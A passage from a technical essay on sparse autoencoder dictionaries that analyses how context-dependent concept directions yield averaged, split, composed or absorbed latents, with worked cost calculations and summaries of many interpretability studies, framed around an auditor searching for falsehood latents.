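Two context-specific latents, one along each vector, leave no error, and only one of them fires at a time. The dictionary could also keep a shared latent and add a correction for each context. With $m = (v_A + v_B)/2$ and $e = (v_A - v_B)/2$, the concept's vector is $m + e$ in context A and $m - e$ in context B. Latents can't have negative strengths, so $e$ and $-e$ each need their own latent. This also leaves no error, but two latents fire whenever the concept is present.

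Now add a penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent. The last column uses $\lambda = 0.1$:

| Arrangement | Latents in the dictionary | Latents active | Squared error | Cost per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One averaged latent | 1 | 1 | 0.3125 | 0.4125 |
| Context-specific latents | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shared latent plus signed differences | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Context-specific latents beat the averaged latent by $(1-c)/2$ whatever the penalty, and they beat the shared latent with corrections by $\lambda$. So once the dictionary has room, context-specific latents are the cheapest choice. (A dictionary could save a latent by using $v_B$ as the shared direction and adding $v_A - v_B$ only in context A, but this still averages 1.5 active latents.)

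An L1 penalty gives the same ranking. The shared latent and its correction have strengths of 0.83 and 0.56, a total of 1.39, while a context-specific latent needs a strength of only 1. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) makes the general argument that whenever two latents combine to build an activation, a single latent pointing straight at it can build it with less total strength, so a wide enough dictionary ends up with one latent for each ray of data. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that L1 can favour extra latents even when the existing ones already span all the directions a concept uses. The penalty shrinks every strength a little, which leaves some error along each active direction. A latent pointing between those directions can reduce this error by more than it adds to the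 penalty.

Their proof doesn't cover TopK, which has no explicit penalty. A second active latent still has a drawback in TopK, because it takes one of the $k$ places that another concept could have used.

### More contexts and a full flip

With $K$ equally common contexts and the same cosine $c$ between every pair of directions, the squared length of $v_1 + \dots + v_K$ is $K + K(K-1)c$. An averaged latent therefore captures $(1 + (K-1)c)/K$ of the concept's squared length and leaves

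$$\frac{(K-1)(1-c)}{K}$$

At $c = 0.375$, this error is 0.42 for three contexts and 0.56 for ten, and it approaches 0.625 as the number of contexts grows. If the dictionary has $n$ latents for the concept and each one averages over its own group of contexts, the error is $(K-n)(1-c)/K$, however the contexts are grouped. Each extra latent reduces the error by $(1-c)/K$ until every context has its own latent.

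In a full flip, $c = -1$ and $v_B = -v_A$. The two vectors cancel, so an averaged latent captures nothing and the error is 1. The best single latent reconstructs one context perfectly and is inactive in the other, for an average error of 1/2. This approach has a lower error than averaging whenever $c$ is negative, so the averaging formulas describe the best single latent only for $c \geq 0$. With two latents, the dictionary can include an opposed pair, one along $v_A$ and one along $-v_A$. Dorrell shows that for data on a line, the best dictionary never needs more than such a pair.

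This assumes that the concept adds nothing when it is absent. If a model instead stores a false statement as $v$ and a true one as $-v$, flipping the direction would make a latent for falsehood fire on true statements. This would be worse for an auditor than a latent that doesn't fire. The fixed probe that Lampinen and colleagues used flipped in this way on questions about the conversation's topic.

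### Too few latents to go round

Real dictionaries have too few latents for every concept in every context. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocating a fixed number of latents. If concept $i$ appears on a share $p_i$ of tokens and costs $L_i(n_i)$ per occurrence when it has $n_i$ latents, the best allocation minimises

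$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

They assume that each latent serves one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular directions. Their main worry is concepts that vary continuously, which could soak up large numbers of latents, but the same sum works for a concept with two context directions. From the costs in the first table, its first latent saves $1 - 0.4125 = 0.5875$ per occurrence and its second saves 0.3125. Suppose four such concepts compete for four latents:

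| Share of tokens with the concept | First latent saves | Second latent saves | Result with four latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0588 | 0.0313 | One latent per context |
| 6% | 0.0353 | 0.0188 | One averaged latent |
| 4% | 0.0235 | 0.0125 | One averaged latent |
| 1% | 0.0059 | 0.0031 | No latent |

A dictionary splits common concepts into separate latents first, while rare concepts have one averaged latent or none. Adding two more latents would split the 6% and 4% concepts and still leave the rarest without one. In general, a concept with these directions gets its second latent before any concept less than about 53% as common gets its first. Deception is presumably rare in most training text, so a dictionary may well have only one latent that averages its directions, or none.

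Rare contexts have the same problem. Suppose only a tenth of the concept's occurrences are in context B, say role-play. The best single latent points only 2.4° away from $v_A$, so it misses 0.2% of the concept's squared length in context A but 83% in context B. Its strength in context B falls to 0.41, which a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 would set to zero. Adding a second latent would reduce the squared error by only 0.084 per occurrence, about a quarter of the reduction when the contexts were equally common. Because the average error is only 8%, an evaluation on ordinary text would hardly show the problem.

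Trained SAEs do blend directions like this. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a single-latent SAE on two perpendicular features, where the second appeared only with the first, in 20% of the first one's occurrences. This is equivalent to one concept whose vector changes in a fifth of its contexts. The latent gave the second feature about a quarter of the first one's weight, close to the 0.24 predicted by the calculation used for the rare context.

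Chanin and colleagues looked for blending in a language model by adding 64 latents to SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, continuing training, and measuring how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones. If each old latent had represented only its own feature, this movement should have been no larger than noise. The movement was smaller in larger dictionaries, but it never reached zero at any size from 128 to 65,536 latents. The experiment didn't separate blending across contexts from other kinds of blending.

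### When context only adds a vector

If the effect of context is purely additive, a dictionary needs far fewer latents than if every concept has a separate direction in every context, because one latent for the concept and one for the context rebuild the activation exactly. For a thousand concepts in 20 contexts, the additive case needs 1,020 latents and the other needs 20,000.

Even then, the dictionary may learn latents that look context-specific. A false statement made in role-play activates two latents, "false statement" and "role-play", which a single latent for "false statement in role-play" could replace. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, analyse this as a trade-off between the number of active latents and the squared error. When concepts occur together often enough, an SAE with limited width and few active latents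 can lower its error by representing them jointly.

In the illustrative setting, the incentive to learn a joint latent is weaker than the incentive to learn a second latent for a real rotation. If half of the concept's occurrences are in role-play, the joint latent reduces the loss by $\lambda/2 = 0.05$ per occurrence of the concept, compared with 0.3125 for a second latent when the direction turns. We therefore expect a dictionary to use latents for rotations first. But a wide enough dictionary could learn both kinds of latent, so finding one for "false statement in role-play" is not enough to show that falsehood has a different direction there without a test on the activations.

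The derivation also leaves out sharing between concepts. If role-play changes a hundred concepts by the same vector, one correction latent can serve all of them. Keeping shared latents and a common correction then requires an extra active latent per token but saves about a hundred dictionary entries, which could be worthwhile when dictionary width is limited.

### Whether training finds the cheapest arrangement

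These comparisons are between ideal solutions, and gradient descent may settle on a worse one. Dorrell provides some evidence that trained dictionaries come close to optimal. He derives conditions that any optimal L1 dictionary must satisfy. For example, no latent can fire only while another is active. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, all 14 million pairs among 3,700 frequently active latents passed the pairwise test on the kind of web text used for training. A dictionary can pass this test without being optimal.

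Some pairs failed when Dorrell applied the same SAE to French and German Wikipedia or to code. One latent, apparently for French loan words in English text, fired widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a particular grammatical latent fired. An auditor could easily run this check on, for example, role-play transcripts before trusting a dictionary on them.

### What each encoder can pick out

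The derivation also assumes that the encoder can activate the right latent in the right context. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that this depends on the encoder's activation rule. They describe the rule as a projection, which replaces the encoder's raw outputs $v$ with the nearest point in some allowed set $S$:

$$g(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \|\pi - v\|^2$$

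For ReLU, $S$ contains all vectors without negative entries. TopK also requires that at most $k$ entries are nonzero. JumpReLU is a shifted ReLU plus a step function, and the step function is a projection onto the corners of a cube.

The set determines the shape of the region in which a latent can fire, and therefore which concepts the latent can isolate. ReLU and JumpReLU regions have flat boundaries, which suit a concept that a single flat boundary can separate from all others. TopK regions are wedges that spread out from a common point, which suit concepts that differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions.

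Hindupur and colleagues then point to two properties of real concepts that break these assumptions. Some concepts are not linearly separable, so no flat boundary isolates them. Concepts also differ in intrinsic dimension. Truth may need only one dimension, while days of the week need two. ReLU and JumpReLU can adapt to differing dimensions but not to curved boundaries. TopK can handle some curved boundaries but activates the same number of latents on every token.

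A concept that flips with context fails to be linearly separable in the same way. In the Danube example, the false statements were at (1, 2) with no preceding text and at (4, −1) after the context that flips the direction, while the true ones were at (1, 0) and (4, 1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (2.5, 0.5), so no straight line separates the false statements from the true ones. A single ReLU latent therefore can't detect falsehood in both contexts, but two latents can, because each can separate one false point from the other three points.

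Even context-specific latents can fail, depending on where the activations lie. Hindupur and colleagues built six clusters of points in a plane, 60° apart, with centres alternately 1 and 3 units from the origin. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains an outer one. They scored latents by F1, which combines the share of a latent's activations that fall in the cluster with the share of the cluster that activates the latent. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK had trouble with both.

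Their second experiment used five clusters in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other encoders activated more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters. This requirement on $k$ matters less for a concept that has a few distinct directions, one for each context. Ten such directions may span ten dimensions, but only one is present at a time, so one active latent is enough.

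### An encoder based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues propose an SAE called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) that allows for both properties. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, a point in activation space, and the encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to every prototype:

$$f(x) = \text{Sparsemax}(-\lambda\, d(x, W)), \qquad d(x,W)_i = \|x - w_i\|^2$$

Here $\lambda$ is a scale learned in training, not a penalty. Sparsemax projects its input onto the set of vectors with nonnegative entries that sum to 1, so the latents with the nearest prototypes have activations that sum to 1 and the rest are exactly zero. The number of active latents can vary from token to token. With prototypes at the four Danube points and $\lambda = 0.5$, the false statement at (4, −1) has squared distances of 0, 4, 10 and 18 to the prototypes, and only the latent whose prototype is at that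 point is active.

SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. Hindupur and colleagues also tested it on a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial English-like grammar, where the concepts were parts of speech, and on a vision model with ten image classes. SpaDE had perfect latents for the parts of speech and for a few of the image classes, and the most selective latents across all ten. In the grammar experiment, they reported the other SAEs' best results from a sweep of settings but reused SpaDE's settings from the synthetic clusters, so the choice of settings didn't favour SpaDE.

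However, they only studied mutually exclusive concepts, such as whether a token is a noun or a verb. A token can belong to a false statement, a role-play and a chemistry question at once. SpaDE also responds to where an activation is, so even a purely additive context could move the activation closer to a different prototype. SpaDE would then probably learn separate latents for a concept whose direction never changed, which is a disadvantage for an auditor who wants one latent per concept.

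Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) later tested SpaDE on overlapping concepts in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and varied how strongly two of these concepts were correlated in the SAEs' training data. On activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, SpaDE identified concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond that. It was not the best method. TopK and an SAE trained on differences between pairs of activations did well, and supervised linear probes beat all the SAEs until the correlation reached 0.9. Most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over several latents, and a classifier typically needed about ten of them before its accuracy levelled off.

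## Concepts split across latents and latents that combine concepts

In the experiment by Mueller and colleagues, a classifier typically needed about ten latents to recognise one concept. An auditor who knows about only two of the ten may miss many places where the concept appears. One common reason a concept occupies several latents is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary.

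In the best-known example, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had about 1 million latents. The dictionary with 4 million latents had two in its place, and the one with 34 million had eleven. These stand for more specific things. For instance, the largest dictionary has latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, with directions close to that of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge.

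Larger dictionaries also contain latents that did not split off from a latent in a smaller dictionary. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents in the same neighbourhood, where the smallest dictionary had no similar latents.

Templeton and colleagues also found that a concept's frequency roughly predicts whether it gets its own latent. Among the chemical elements, cities, animals and foods they checked, a concept had about an even chance of having its own latent if it appeared once in every $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of latents that ever fire (about 12 million in the largest dictionary). They did not test combinations of concepts, but if the same rule holds for them, we can use it to predict when a concept will have context-specific latents. Suppose a certain kind of false claim appears once per million tokens and 5% of those claims occur in role-play. The combination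 then appears once per 20 million tokens, which is probably too rare for a latent of its own. At 20%, it would appear once per 5 million tokens and probably would get one.

### Matching latents across widths

To look for splits systematically, take dictionaries of several widths for the same layer of the same model. For each latent in a larger dictionary, find the latent in the smaller one with the most similar direction, and then compare the tokens on which the two fire. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting by these firing patterns. If the broad latent fires on the set of tokens $P$ and the narrower ones fire on $C_1, \dots, C_r$, a clean split has

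$$P \approx C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_r, \qquad C_i \cap C_j \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } i \neq j$$

So an auditor should measure how much of $P$ the narrow latents together cover, how often they fire outside $P$, and how much they overlap.

Comparing latents one pair at a time is much less reliable. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, work out an idealised split in which each narrow latent copies the broad latent's activation on its own share of the text. The similarity between their firing patterns, measured as a cosine over tokens, is

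$$\rho_i = \sqrt{m_i/m}$$

where $m_i/m$ is the narrow latent's share of the broad latent's total squared activation. With eleven equal pieces, each piece has a similarity of only 0.30 to the broad latent, although the split is perfect. A cut-off of 0.7 would accept only pieces with at least 49% of the total, so it could never find more than two.

They also prove that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. If two latents fire in different contexts but share a direction, the concept probably has the same direction in both contexts, and the autoencoder has only divided the contexts between the latents. If their directions differ too, the concept may have changed direction between contexts, or each latent's direction may include part of a vector for its context.

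A probe can find concepts split across latents within a single dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (2024) uses a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier limited to $k$ latents, and looks for a jump in its F1 score when $k$ increases by one. From $k=1$ to $k=2$, F1 hardly changed for the concept "starts with the letter N" but rose sharply for "starts with the letter L", because one latent covered capital L and another covered lower-case l.

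When a concept is split across more latents, adding a second latent to the probe raises F1 by less. If two latents each cover half of a concept with no false alarms, adding the second raises F1 from 0.67 to 1. With eleven equal pieces, it raises F1 only from 0.17 to 0.31, so it is better to keep adding latents until the score levels off. The signs of the probe's weights also matter, because a second latent can help by cancelling the first one's false alarms. In that case its weight is negative, and it isn't a piece of the concept.

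### Whether a split follows context, subtype or chance

None of these tests explains why a concept split. The narrow latents might each cover a different context or a different kind of example, or they might be an accident of training. To tell these apart, change one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Keep the same | Change | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The statement, word for word | The surrounding text | A different latent fires |
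| Subtype | The surrounding text | The kind of statement | A different latent fires |
| Chance | The text and the SAE's training data | The SAE's random seed | The concept splits differently or not at all |

For false statements, the context test could put the same claims into an exam and a role-play, and the subtype test could compare false claims about geography with those about chemistry. Both tests need claims that the auditor didn't use to find the latents. More than one explanation can be right, for instance if a latent fires only on chemistry claims in exams.

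The concept of San Francisco seems to have split by subtype, since Alcatraz and the Presidio are different places. Cunningham and colleagues found several latents for the apostrophe, each specific to a context, which looks more like a split by context. Shi and colleagues mention this result and think such cases need a causal test of whether the narrow latents play distinct roles in the model.

The answer can depend on how the auditor defines the concept. In a study of latents that fire together, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found three latents in Gemma 2 2B for possessive apostrophes, one that fires mainly after named people or groups, one after generic people ("plaintiffs'") and one after things ("the lattice's"). These latents differ by context if the concept is "apostrophe", but by subtype if it is "possession". An auditor faces the same choice with a lie told in character, which could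 be an ordinary falsehood in an unusual context or a distinct kind of falsehood. Fixing the wording of the test statements in advance at least makes clear which question the test answers.

A split that passes the context test doesn't show that the concept's direction rotated, because an additive context effect can also activate a different latent.

### Blue squares and composed latents

A latent for "false statement in role-play" fires where "false statement" and "role-play" overlap. It is a piece of "false statement", because it covers only some false statements, and also a composed latent, because it combines the two concepts. Whether it looks like a piece or a combination depends on which latent of the smaller dictionary we compare it with.

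*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which fire on a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only the "blue square" latent fires. Each colour and each shape is then split across three latents.

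The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active latent than for two, as derived earlier. *C²R* (2026) proves for two latents that both L1 and TopK favour splitting or absorption over separate latents when the reconstructions are equally good.

Composed latents can also produce false positives. Let $v$ and $u$ be perpendicular unit vectors, with $v$ the direction for falsehood and $u$ the direction for role-play. A ReLU latent along $v + u$, with no bias, fires at 1.41 on a false statement in role-play, but it also fires at 0.71 on a true statement in role-play and on a false statement outside it. The latent would match the label "false statement in role-play" only with a threshold between 0.71 and 1.41.

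The composed latent's direction gives some evidence about whether role-play rotates the falsehood vector. If role-play only adds a vector, the direction for "false statement in role-play" should be a weighted sum of $v$ and $u$. Suppose instead that role-play turns the falsehood vector by 68°, the angle in the earlier derivation, and the new vector is still perpendicular to $u$. If $u$ and $v$ are equally long, they leave 43% of the composed direction's squared length unexplained. If $u$ is three times as long as $v$, the same rotation leaves only 9% unexplained. A large rotation can therefore be hard to detect from the dictionary when the context vector is long, which is a good reason to measure the activations directly.

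SAEs learn combinations of features even in very simple settings. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, used two pairs of features, such as two colours and two shapes. Every example had one feature from each pair, and all four combinations were equally common. They trained a small network to store the features in two dimensions, where each pair had its own axis with one feature at each end. They then trained SAEs on the network's activations.

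The SAEs mostly learned directions between the axes, and each of these directions stood for a combination of features. In the first experiment, only one of five SAEs found any of the original features. That might be because these SAEs had only seen combinations, so Anders and colleagues changed the data so that 75% of examples contained a single feature. More SAEs then found the original features, but not reliably. Adding a penalty on similar directions didn't help.

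This toy model is unusual in having as many combinations as features, four of each, so a dictionary of combinations needs no extra latents. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the original features when each set has many features and each combination is rare. Context may be closer to the toy model than we'd like, since a concept might occur in only a few common kinds of text.

### Latents that fire together

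In narrower dictionaries, several latents often jointly represent a combination. Clarke and colleagues looked for such groups in SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They measured the link between two latents by dividing the number of tokens on which both fired by the number on which at least one fired. They removed the weakest links until no connected group had more than 200 latents, then plotted the activations of some groups.

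In one Gemma group, a central latent fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantities, and others distinguish "one of", "some of" and "all of". The phrase "many of" activates the "some of" latent more than the "all of" latent, while "almost all of" activates the "all of" latent more. Another group, in GPT-2 small, distinguishes different uses of "how". When it is unclear whether "how" begins a question, several of the group's latents fire at once.

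A latent's meaning can also depend on which other latents are active. One group of GPT-2 latents has one for each day of the week and an eighth that, on its own, looks like a second latent for Tuesday. When the eighth fires with one of the day latents, it indicates that the day's name has no space before it. An auditor who labelled each latent from its strongest examples would mislabel the eighth.

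The groups became smaller and less common as the dictionaries got wider. This fits the coloured shapes example, where a small dictionary combines a "blue" latent with a "square" latent and a large one has a single latent for blue squares. Clarke and colleagues searched for interpretable groups by hand, so their examples can't be used to estimate how common such groups are.

### Stitching and meta-SAEs

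Leask and colleagues developed two methods to find out what larger dictionaries add. The first, stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the effect on reconstruction. They applied it to eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. It has four steps:

1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller one.
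2. Call the latent "novel" if this is below 0.7 (0.4 for the Gemma SAEs), and otherwise call it a "reconstruction" latent.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller dictionary one at a time.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller dictionary that it resembles. Then replace the smaller dictionary's latents, one linked group at a time, with their counterparts from the larger one.

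In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) were novel compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary reconstructed activations considerably worse on tokens where this latent fired.

On average, adding novel latents reduced the error but made more latents fire per token. Swapping in the reconstruction latents reduced it further and made fewer latents fire. By repeating these steps, Leask and colleagues went gradually from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288. Since adding novel latents reduced the error, the smaller dictionaries had missed some information altogether, and splitting explains only part of what a larger dictionary adds.

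Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". The cut-off of 0.7 only just allows this, because a latent that combines $n$ perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each, which is 0.71 for two directions and 0.58 for three. So stitching could label a combination of three known concepts "novel". Latents below the cut-off did improve the reconstruction on average, so the label is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't prove that a given latent represents something new.

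The second method, the meta-SAE, can find combinations with more parts. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on another dictionary's directions instead of on the model's activations. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, and about four meta-latents fire on each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

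To check whether such breakdowns make sense, they gave a language model descriptions of the meta-latents active on a latent and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled latents from ordinary SAEs of a similar size, which suggests that the large dictionary reuses directions that smaller dictionaries represent separately.

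But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% might be noise or might include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous scientists. An error this large also makes the meta-SAE unsuitable for the rotation test above, because a 68° turn there left 43% unexplained. An auditor who wants to know whether role-play rotates the falsehood direction should fit the two relevant directions rather than rely on a general meta-SAE.

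Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, uses a meta-SAE during training to discourage combinations. The main SAE's loss includes a penalty for each latent $i$,

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat d_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction, $\hat d_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and $\sigma$ controls how sharply the penalty falls as the error grows. The penalty is near 1 for a direction that the meta-SAE can easily build from shared parts. Training alternates between the two SAEs, so the meta-SAE keeps adapting to the new directions.

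On GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5%. The score for predicting a latent's activations from its written description rose from 0.230 to 0.248. These gains are modest, and only 51.6% of matched latents had better descriptions. The squared reconstruction error also rose by 9.3%. The strongest penalty made latents' firing more correlated. Levinson's results for Gemma 2 9B come from SAEs that had not finished training, and the changes in correlation were small and mixed.

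The individual examples are more encouraging. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the jointly trained one had separate latents for its senses in "too hot" and "me too". The latter also had separate latents for three senses of "let". This kind of context-dependent split is desirable because the word's meaning changes with context.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

The test for chance compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two such SAEs with about 32,000 latents on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents to maximise the average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine between the two encoder directions and the cosine between the two decoder directions were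 both at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the latents were shared across seeds, and only 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. When the Pythia SAE was trained with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. For example, one fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A second training run may therefore not find a latent even if it is easy to interpret.

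Wider dictionaries had less in common, as did dictionaries that used more latents per token. Longer training increased the overlap. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran a larger version of the experiment, with 96 SAEs for GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had one with a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. The results depended heavily on the type of SAE:

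| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them affected the reconstruction much less than removing stable latents, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents. This is only partly reassuring for an auditor, because what an auditor looks for is also rare and may matter on only a few tokens.

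The unstable latents' individual directions changed from seed to seed, but together they occupied much the same part of activation space, so they were not pure noise. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 features into a two-dimensional plane and trained several SAEs. The SAEs recovered the plane but divided it differently, and a latent from one SAE had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another.

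A concept whose direction takes many values across contexts might behave the same way. Each seed would then divide the contexts differently, so the split would fail the test for chance even though the rotation was real. An auditor whose latents don't recur should also check whether the space they span recurs, by measuring how well one seed's latents for the concept can reconstruct the other seed's directions. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their evidence doesn't show that every unstable latent arises this way.

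Latents are hard to match when one dictionary splits a concept and another doesn't. Suvorikova and colleagues allow partial matches. They weight each latent by its share of its dictionary's total squared activation, then distribute that weight among the other dictionary's latents, favouring those that fire on the same tokens. In SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, 98.75% of the weight of one latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" went to a latent in the other dictionary with the same top words. This made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight, so the second latent also captured something the first did not.

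The matches between latents also changed with the text. Suvorikova and colleagues compared stories about families with stories about animals, and the fraction of weight going to a given counterpart differed between the two in 91 of 120 tests. The family stories also produced slightly more disagreement between dictionaries overall, but this difference was not clearly present in three larger models. An auditor interested in role-play should match latents on role-play text, since a match found on encyclopaedia articles may not apply to it.

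They also define a causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each latent's contribution is removed. It multiplies the two latents' effects token by token, so it is zero for any pair that never fires on the same token. Two context-specific latents for falsehood, one for exams and one for role-play, would therefore count as causally unrelated even if they had the same effect on the output. An auditor would need to test each latent in its own context and then compare the effects.

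### When splitting is only a change of resolution

Many researchers don't regard splitting as an error. A map of San Francisco can show one city or eleven neighbourhoods, and neither version is wrong. Leask and colleagues take a similar view and recommend trying several autoencoder widths to find the one that suits the task.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make a stronger case for large dictionaries. They assume that each activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions, which they call atoms, and prove that larger dictionaries with suitable sparsity recover more of the common atoms. They then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary.

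The theory also predicts that some splits will reverse as the dictionary grows. With one latent, a dictionary might learn "pet". With two, it might learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", which reconstruct the data well but leave no latent that fires on all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. Peng and colleagues found an example with words that begin with "a". In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on 88 to 100% of words in each of four groups ("ab", "ah", "ap" and "as"). With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent fired on only 24 to 39% of words in three of the groups. With 131,072, a latent again fired on at least 93% of words in every group.

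The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest one, so tight sparsity seems to have caused at least this split. They suspect that it also split the concept of San Francisco, and that each narrow latent may combine a shared direction for the area with something more specific.

This suggests a way to tell a rotation from an additive context effect. If role-play only adds a vector, a wide dictionary that can use more latents per token should eventually recover a general latent for falsehood. If role-play rotates falsehood, no single direction fits every context, and the split should persist. The test isn't conclusive, since a dictionary could also represent a rotation with a shared latent and a correction. Peng and colleagues also assume fixed directions and have not tested the theory on the residual streams that auditors usually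 study.

A finer resolution does no harm if the auditor can recombine the narrow latents, which requires them to cover everything the broad one did. Sometimes they don't, for instance when a general latent is inactive wherever a narrower one fires. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another failure, in which "punctuation" splits into commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general. If the model's behaviour depends on the general category, removing the comma latent alone will have little effect, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use punctuation.

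The auditor also has to know about every latent the concept is split across. Someone who labels eight of eleven equally common latents for deception will catch only 73% of the cases, even if every label is perfect. The missing latents will probably be those for contexts the auditor did not think to sample, so the share caught could be much lower in unusual conversations.

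## General latents that stay silent where a narrower one fires

In the clearest cases of splitting, the general latent is missing from the larger dictionary, so an auditor can see that it is gone. In other cases, called feature absorption, the general latent is still there, has an obvious label and fires on most of the right examples, but misses some because a narrower latent fires on them instead.

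*A is for Absorption* describes a dictionary for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B in which one latent fires on words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. This latent doesn't fire on "short", although the model can identify the word's first letter. A latent for variants of "short" fires instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Someone who labelled the first latent from the examples that activate it most strongly would have no reason to suspect that it misses some words beginning with S.

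### Why a gap lowers the loss

Let the unit vector $v$ stand for "starts with S" and a perpendicular unit vector $u$ for "this word is 'short'". The second concept never occurs without the first, so the activation is $v$ for a word such as "sand" and $v + u$ for "short". Two latents can represent this in two ways:

| Code | Latent 1 reads | Latent 1 adds | Latent 2 reads | Latent 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
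| Separate | $v$ | $v$ | $u$ | $u$ |
| Absorbing | $v - u$ | $v$ | $u$ | $v + u$ |

On "sand", both codes activate latent 1 at strength 1 and reconstruct $v$ exactly. On "short", the separate code activates both latents and rebuilds $v + u$. In the absorbing code, latent 1 has a pre-activation of

$$(v - u)\cdot(v + u) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

so it stays off, and latent 2 rebuilds $v + u$ alone. The reconstruction is equally good, but only one latent is active. With an L0 penalty, this saves $\lambda$ every time the word "short" appears. An L1 penalty also falls. If training keeps every dictionary direction at length 1, latent 2 needs a strength of 1.41 to add $v + u$, compared with a total strength of 2 in the separate code.

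There is also a smooth path from one code to the other. Let latent 1 read $v - \delta u$ and latent 2 add $u + \delta v$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. *A is for Absorption* proves that, without rescaling the directions, the expected total strength is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{general only}}$$

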